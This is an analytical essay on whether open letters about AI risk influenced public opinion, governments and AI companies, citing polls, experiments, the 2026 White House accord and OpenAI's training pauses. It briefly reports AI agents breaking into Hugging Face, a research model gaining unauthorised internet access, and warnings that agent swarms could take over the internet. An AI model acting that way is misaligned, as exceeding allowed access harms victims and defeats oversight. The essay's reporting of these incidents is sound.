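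The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) ran two polls closer to the statement's release. In April 2023, it asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It asked 2,407 people the same question on 2 and 3 June, just after the statement came out. The share who worried at most a little was 71 percent in April and 68 percent in June.

Rethink Priorities also compared the full range of answers. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than one chosen from the earlier poll, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Hinton had left Google between the polls, so his warning and the statement together seem to have had little immediate effect on everyday worry. But three days may have been too short for many people to hear about the statement.

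In the June poll, 59 percent of respondents agreed with the statement when they read it, and 26 percent disagreed. The poll did not ask what they had thought before, so most of those who agreed may already have held that view. Respondents' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 varied widely. The average was 26 percent and the median was 15 percent, but the most common answer was around 1 percent.

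The April poll bears on common knowledge because respondents guessed what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. About 9 percent thought so, while the average guess was 18 percent and the median was 13 percent. The public therefore seems to have overestimated how many people were worried, whereas the men in Riyadh underestimated support for women working. This means a letter could not have reassured many people that their fear was more common than they thought.

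Rethink Priorities pointed out that some people may instead have hidden their own fear but guessed honestly about others'. The poll cannot rule this out, and it does not show what engineers thought about their colleagues. Dan Hendrycks believed that people in AI made the opposite mistake.

### Public opinion in 2026

By late 2026, Americans were uneasy about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random instead of letting them volunteer. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

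Roser also cites a September poll in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Comparing this figure with the 46 percent from April 2023 would exaggerate the change, because Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to say yes to than YouGov's question about the end of the human race.

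YouGov's own question is a better measure of the trend. According to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could read the same letters and the same news about the Hugging Face break-in, so neither the letters nor the news explains the difference by itself. Liberals may trust the letters' signers more, or they may have become more suspicious of AI companies for political reasons.

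Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then stayed between 50 and 52 percent. We cannot attribute the jump to the letters, because ChatGPT became popular in the same period and Pew's question covers everything from job losses to extinction.

### Experiments with headlines and wording

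An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the effect of the news around it, because researchers decide at random who sees the message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

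The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

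A quarter of a point is a modest effect for five alarming stories in a row. Most people see such stories one at a time, mixed with other news, and may forget them by the next day. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test open letters, so the result does not show whether a list of eminent names increases the message's effect.

Polls about the 2023 pause letter provide weak evidence on whether the letters changed public discussion. YouGov asked about a pause in three ways, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. According to Rethink Priorities, support was between 58 and 61 percent in all three versions, so mentioning the signers made little difference, at least to people answering a poll. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent support when its own question said that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. It also used different participants,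 so the lower figure may have another cause.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect human extinction to their own lives. In their message tests, concern grew more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on public communication, so they have a professional interest in which messages work. But their result fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people consistently thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

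To test the Center for AI Safety's hope directly, researchers could show one group the statement with its signatories, a second group the statement without the names, and a third group nothing. They would then ask all participants how comfortable they would feel raising the risk with a manager. Participants would need to work in technology, because the general public has no reason to fear what an AI company's managers think.

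### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Nature*'s editors objected that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. A parliamentary committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence can't use it to examine a welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. Some critics add that the signers want regulation that suits their companies, but the objection about attention would matter even if every signer were sincere.

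Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this objection and mostly found no support for it. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risk also rated AI's capacity to cause present harm slightly higher, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third, they found no reliable change in either direction.

In the second experiment, however, headlines about existential risk lowered people's ratings of how serious the impact of present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten. This narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants, but they were all American, while half of those in the second were British. A small distraction effect in Britain is therefore still possible.

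Other evidence suggests that people can worry about both extinction and more immediate harms from AI. YouGov found that between March and June 2025, concern about human extinction rose from 37 to 43 percent, while the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as saying that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

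None of this shows what happens to the attention of editors, legislators or funders. They have to choose between issues, as when a charity decides which organisation gets a grant, while a survey participant can be very worried about both deepfakes and extinction. The two speeches are slightly reassuring on this point. Sunak also spoke about fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse, and he wanted his new AI Safety Institute to examine bias as well as the most extreme risks. Von der Leyen followed the quotation with a call to adopt the AI Act, which covers many present harms. Two speeches are a small sample, though, and shorter ones may leave more out.

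### What people might have said without the letters

The letters came out in the middle of a great deal of other news.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| Early May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns about AI |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the *Statement on AI Risk* |
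| September and October 2023 | Von der Leyen and Sunak quote it |
| Mid-July 2026 | More than 200 economists, AI researchers and others warn about AI's economic effects |
| About 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July 2026 | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Several polls find widespread fear of AI |

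The extinction statement can't explain the public concern that YouGov had already found in April 2023. The pause letter might have contributed to that concern, but so might GPT-4, which came out only eight days before the letter. Public opinion would probably have been much the same without the extinction statement, but von der Leyen and Sunak would have had to use other words. They might have spoken only about loss of control, which sounds less final than extinction.

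Causes are even harder to separate in 2026. The organisers had probably begun work on the pacing letter before the break-in became public, since they had to agree on a text and find more than a thousand signers. But the break-in probably brought the letter more signatures and press coverage. The caption on ABC7's story described workers calling for a slowdown "after extensive OpenAI security incident", so readers who learned about the letter there also learned about the break-in.

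Other letters were also getting attention. *We Must Act Now*, a warning about jobs that beSpacific covered on 14 July 2026, had signers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Willison described another letter that month, which defended AI models that anyone can download. Someone who became more willing to discuss AI that summer could have been responding to any of these letters.

By September, people had also heard from Coxon, whose posts spread widely without an organiser or a list of names. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents to one poll saw a moderate risk, "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". That timing doesn't show that the warnings caused the concern. In another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping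 it. Many signers of the pacing letter wanted something close to this, but people could easily have come to the same view after hearing that AI agents had hacked a company.

A letter can also reveal a change that has already happened. The pacing letter gave thezvi more hope, partly because of its impact and partly because it was evidence that such a letter could get so much support. If a thousand employees were ready to sign before anyone asked them, the organisers showed everyone else a willingness to speak that already existed.

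### Famous signers and ordinary employees

What leading figures say has fairly clearly changed. After the pacing letter, Axios observed that company co-founders and chief scientists were increasingly leading the campaign for a slowdown, which had once belonged to AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. About six weeks later, according to Axios, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

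Pachocki can say this at little risk to his job, but an engineer several levels below him may not have the same freedom. About a year after their chief executives signed the 2023 statement, some employees were still confiding their fears to Gladstone AI or signing the insiders' letter anonymously.

But some of them were criticising their own employers, and a general statement from a chief executive would not have made that criticism much safer. The statement may still have helped other employees to mention extinction in meetings, but such conversations leave no public record.

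By 2026 more employees were speaking openly, including some of Coxon's colleagues. But many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* still withheld their names, though some may simply have wanted privacy.

Employees can benefit from their leaders' statements by quoting them, as Stephanie Chan did in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. But this would be little help to an engineer who thinks her company should cancel its next model, unless her chief executive has suggested cancelling it too.

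## What governments and companies did after the letters

No AI company stopped training models after the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. After the later letters, governments held a summit and set up safety institutes, lawmakers introduced whistleblower bills, and company leaders signed an accord at the White House. But most of these steps are not binding, and some would probably have happened without a letter.

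A letter is more likely to have contributed to a change if an official cites it, or if the change matches an unusual request in the letter. It is less likely to have contributed if the change began before the letter came out, or if another event around the same time explains the change just as well.

| Letter | What the signers asked, and of whom | What followed | Binding? | Evidence that the letter contributed |
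|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies should stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, or governments should make them | No company paused and no government intervened | Nothing to bind | None |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Extinction risk should be a global priority (addressed to nobody in particular) | British summit, then safety institutes in several countries | No | Sunak quoted it when he announced the British institute, but his government had begun earlier |
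| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | AI companies should make four commitments on criticism and retaliation | New company policies on raising concerns | Mostly not | Partial match with the requests, but the biggest concessions came before the letter |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | The signers asked nothing of lawmakers | California's SB 53 and federal whistleblower bills | SB 53 is, the federal bills are not law | Supporters of the federal bill cite the letter, and the bill addresses its main complaint about the law |
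| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | Voluntary accord on audits, September 2026 | No, only "morally" | Weak, because the accord has no pacing tools and followed several security incidents |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The same | US-China dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No duty to slow AI | Timing only |

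### A pause and a summit

*OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that more than 30,000 people signed the pause letter and no lab stopped. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signer, launched a competing AI company, xAI, within months.

Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter and gave no sign that he was agreeing to its request.

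The *Statement on AI Risk* contained no specific request, so almost any government interest in AI safety could count as a response. Eight days after it was published, the British government announced that it would host a global summit on the subject. At the summit, in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and several other countries followed.

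Rishi Sunak quoted the statement in the speech that announced the British institute. But in April 2023, before the statement came out, his government had promised £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. He had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before their signatures appeared on the statement, so they did not need an open letter to reach him. He probably already wanted the policy and quoted the statement to support it.

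The declaration created no duties for AI companies. The American institute has also had trouble staying independent of politicians. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Evaluators may find it harder to report that a model is dangerous if they answer to people who want AI to advance quickly.

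### Promises and bills after the insiders' letter

OpenAI and Anthropic had both started to drop non-disparagement agreements before *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June 2024, so it is hard to credit the letter with ending them. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign one, and the press coverage of his refusal, explain OpenAI's decision much better.

The letter may have had more influence on the companies' later policies on raising concerns, because its signers had asked for anonymous channels and protection from retaliation. But the companies adopted only part of what the signers asked for. The signers also wanted protection for people who go public after other routes fail, and OpenAI still treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

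The letter may have influenced lawmakers more than companies, although the signers had not addressed lawmakers. The signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover dangers that were still legal, and Senator Grassley's bill would close that gap. Sayidali and colleagues open their argument for the bill with Kokotajlo and the letter. This shows that campaigners found the letter useful, but not that it led Grassley to introduce the bill.

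Sayidali and colleagues also point out that financial whistleblower laws came after disasters. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. They want Congress to protect AI workers before anything comparable happens. California has already protected a small group of these workers.

### Washington's answer to *Pacing the Frontier*

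A week after *Pacing the Frontier* came out, the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures it did not disclose, Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Because the measures were not disclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned pacing.

By September the administration's public position was that worried companies should slow down by themselves. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected two things he thought the companies wanted in return: an exemption from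 antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and a government approval process that would take precedence over product liability law, which lets people sue over harmful products.

A week later Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, similarly told Fox News that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can simply stop without being forced to, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026). President Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026). That weekend he promised to do nothing that could stifle AI, but also announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response if AI systems got out of control.

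The signers had anticipated this answer. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose two companies would each delay a dangerous model by six months if the other did the same. Telling each company that it is free to stop does not solve this problem, because a company that waits alone loses customers and researchers, and the other still releases its model on the original date.

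The companies could agree to hold back products, but such a deal between competitors might break antitrust law. Sacks thought they were exaggerating this obstacle so that they could "form a cartel". They could test his view by asking the Justice Department, which can tell businesses in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement.

#### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. The companies promised to adopt robust internal controls and to have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. Each would also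 have a committee of its board evaluate the auditors' reports.

House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding". On the day of the signing, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, found the accord's scope and enforcement unclear. The text, which Trump posted that evening, left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

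Outside auditors could make AI companies safer, and their reports might support a worried employee's warning. But the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the government to prepare for an industry-wide slowdown, which an auditor who finds weak controls at one company cannot bring about. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that would be bigger than the industrial revolution. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

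There is little evidence that the letter led to the accord. The White House held the meeting to address Americans' fears about AI, and by then people had heard about the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation and other hacking by AI agents. In a widely discussed blog post that month, Amodei had also warned that within 6 to 12 months, swarms of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He called for independent safety monitors inside AI companies and stronger regulation, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. His proposal for monitors is closer to the accord than anything in the letter is.

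#### China

The letter asked for an international effort, but what followed was more modest. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

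A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing suspected a deliberate attack. It would not let either country check whether the other had slowed down its AI research, which a deliberate slowdown would require.

Kratsios wanted to talk to China about avoiding shared risks, and Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Trump seemed less interested. When asked about cooperation a few days after the visit, he said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." A government with that view does not seem to have taken up the signers' request.

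### What changed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff seem to have had more effect on their own company than the letters had on governments. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

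OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson welcomed internal debate but told Curi that the company's policy positions depend on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it is advancing. The two explanations are compatible, since the researchers who argue for regulation are often the first to see a new model's abilities. Another reason, according to Curi's sources, was that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to make the rules as favourable as possible.

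Internal messages could help separate these explanations by showing who argued for each bill and when. So could evidence of whether companies with less outspoken researchers changed their positions at the same time.

#### The $25 million that Brockman did not give

The case of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offers better evidence of staff influence. In 2025, he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI or limits on data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The group had said that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

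Brockman called the donation personal, but some OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In early June, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a blog post about outside political groups before it was published, according to internal messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). OpenAI then said publicly that no such group spoke for it.

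Ten days after the post came out, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. He had "no plans to donate more at this time". Stan (2026) writes in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman never announced this publicly, and that The New York Times revealed it at the end of September.

In his message, Brockman linked his decision to his employees' discomfort, and he wrote it before anyone outside could praise him for it. But the second payment was already late, since Leading the Future had told The New York Times to expect it in the first quarter of 2026, so he may have had doubts for months. He had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in presenting the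 decision as a victory.

*Pacing the Frontier* cannot have caused the reversal, because it came out at least four weeks after Brockman's message. Complaints inside the company evidently mattered more in this case than an open letter. Leading the Future had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so losing Brockman's second donation did not leave it short of money.

#### The training pauses

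In August and September 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of the work on its models, which looks much more like what the signers of the 2023 pause letter had wanted. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

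OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns. The next day Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." He used the letter's vocabulary, but security incidents explain the company's actions better than the letter does. The first pause came about four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the second followed the discovery of another failure.

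Earlier that year, two employees reportedly told executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate, but the tests continued. OpenAI stopped training only after its agents broke into another company's systems. Employees may still have influenced how long the pauses lasted or what the company fixed during them.

Kratsios could also partly answer the signers by pointing to the pauses, which show that a leading company can stop by itself for a week or two and remain a leading company. The pauses don't show whether it could do so for a year, and the signers were concerned with a slowdown long enough to develop new security measures and oversight.

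### What Google staff won in 2018

Google employees had an earlier and clearer success with a letter to their own chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In 2018 they asked him to cancel the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter when The New York Times reported on it in April. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned in protest.

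On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI weapons.

The staff request that Google end its Project Maven contract had nothing to do with extinction, but it was easier to grant than many requests about AI risk would be. Pichai could end the contract without waiting for Congress, China or a competitor to act, and staff could easily check whether he had. The contract was also worth little to a company of Google's size, while abandoning its most advanced AI model would have cost far more.

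The success was limited, because Google finished its existing work and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. A company can also reverse a policy it adopted under pressure from employees once the pressure has gone, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

The closest equivalent for severe AI risk might be a letter asking an AI company to delay a named model until an outside evaluator has tested its containment. The chief executive could agree to that without anyone else's approval, and everyone could see whether the company released the model before the tests were finished.

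### Why letters stall

A thousand people can usually agree to sign only a modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* does not specify what should trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it, as 虎嗅网 pointed out. An official could present the incident channel with China as support for "an international effort" and consider the request met, while a signer who expected a system for verifying training runs would see almost no progress. It would be hard to prove either of them wrong because the letter contains no deadline or test of success.

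The 1,171 AI workers who signed also threatened no action if the US government refused, and the government loses nothing directly by refusing. By contrast, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within a week. Investors were pressing for his return too, but the board risked losing nearly all the company's staff.

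The organisers could have added a sentence: "If the government has not appointed a team to develop these tools by 1 December, we will not work on training the next model." Officials and employers would then have had to take the letter much more seriously. But many people who were happy to sign the original would have refused, and those who depended on the job for a visa would have had the most to lose. Even so, twenty researchers whom a company cannot replace might have more influence by making this threat than a thousand employees have by signing a letter without it.

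Even a government that believes the warnings may have aims that conflict with the request. At the September meeting, Trump praised the executives for a technology he said would bring "unbelievable growth". Spending on data centres had lifted the economy and the stock market, and he described AI as a race with China that would have one winner. From that point of view, international tools for slowing AI development threaten American leadership.

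Some requests also require more than their recipient can deliver. The US government can start work on pacing tools by itself, but it can't make China accept them. Officials can more easily ignore a request when they can blame another country for its failure.

The signers could start part of the work themselves. John Schulman wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like AI companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Their engineers could, for example, develop a way for an outsider to confirm, without seeing a company's secrets, that a training run had stopped.

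### Zuckerberg's objection

On the day *Pacing the Frontier* came out, Mark Zuckerberg published an article in The Wall Street Journal titled *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. According to 虎嗅网, he was puzzled that many of the people building AI talk so much about doom, and he thought it dangerous to believe that AI is safe only if power over it is extremely concentrated.

He has a point about power, because anyone who could slow every frontier AI company could also favour some of them, or let a government's own projects continue while others waited. The signers did not explain who would control the tools or how to prevent such abuse.

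The letters did not call for concentrating power over AI in a few companies. An international system could apply the same limit to everyone and let participants check one another. Zuckerberg's argument does not show that loss of control is unlikely. If advanced AI could kill everyone, giving it to more people may add to the danger. If it could not, a system for controlling the whole industry might be a greater threat than the technology. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about whether Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power should come first.

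Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter and said that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Two months later, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, thereby accepting outside audits, at least voluntary ones. He and the chief executives who backed the letter all have a commercial interest in the debate.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics, including Sacks in his remark about a cartel, accuse the leading AI companies of using warnings to protect themselves from competition. 虎嗅网 quotes a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who asked whether the signers wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose, now that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had just reached the top of a ranking and openly available models were catching up.

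Regulation could help the leading AI companies in two ways. If every company had to slow down together, the company in front would stay in front. Regulation can also cost small companies more relative to their size. Suppose each developer had to pay $10 million a year for an audit. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up with $15 million in the bank might have to close.

In July 2026, four days before it endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in signing a letter that supported openly available models and opposed early limits on them. This invites suspicion. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but a company that endorses both has not yet given up much.

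One reply is that many signers had nothing to gain. Yoshua Bengio works at a university, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google before he signed the extinction statement. The insiders who signed *A Right to Warn* risked their careers to ask for a right to criticise their companies. This reply is weaker for *Pacing the Frontier*, because all its signers worked for AI companies and many probably owned equity. A rule that protected their employer could make them richer, though a long slowdown could reduce the value of their shares.

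Some requests would also restrict the signers' own employers first, because the companies closest to automating AI research would be the first to reach any limit on it. Existing laws in California and New York offer some reassurance about the burden on small competitors, since they place their main safety duties on large developers. But a limit can still benefit the leading company if it also holds back its competitors.

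A company's position on the details of legislation will be more informative than a signature on a letter. If it supports pacing in general but asks lawmakers to exempt its own unreleased models, the charge looks right. If it supports audits that could delay its next release, even when a competitor is about to overtake it, the charge looks much less plausible. OpenAI's late support for the California bill is modest evidence against the charge, though Curi's sources would say the company was making the best of rules it could not avoid.

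The warning could be true even if the motive behind it were selfish. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from talking about fires, but people still need to know whether their building is burning. A selfish motive would be a reason to rely more on evidence from people outside the company, such as independent evaluators, and from employees who disagree with their executives.

### Whether researchers weakened OpenAI in Washington

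Employees who succeed in changing their company's position may reduce its influence with policymakers. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that OpenAI was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy", because its researchers had "neutered" it. Policymakers had grown frustrated with AI companies that switched between opposing and supporting the same proposal.

The complaint is believable up to a point. An official negotiating with OpenAI's executives wants to know that the company will keep its side of a deal, and a petition with a thousand names or a revolt on Slack makes that less certain. Curi reports that researchers had also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon.

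It is still the opinion of one unnamed person close to an administration that did not want more regulation. Such a person might call OpenAI weak simply because it had stopped opposing state laws. A White House official told Curi that the company had been "an incredible partner" and pointed to the accord, but the president had just announced that accord, so the official also had an obvious reason to be polite. Still, Brockman signed the accord alongside the heads of the other leading companies, so OpenAI had not lost its place in the negotiations.

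OpenAI could also lose influence in the White House and still have it elsewhere. During the same period, it was working more closely with state lawmakers, who were the ones writing binding rules. Employees who wanted those rules may have thought them worth some loss of influence with the administration.
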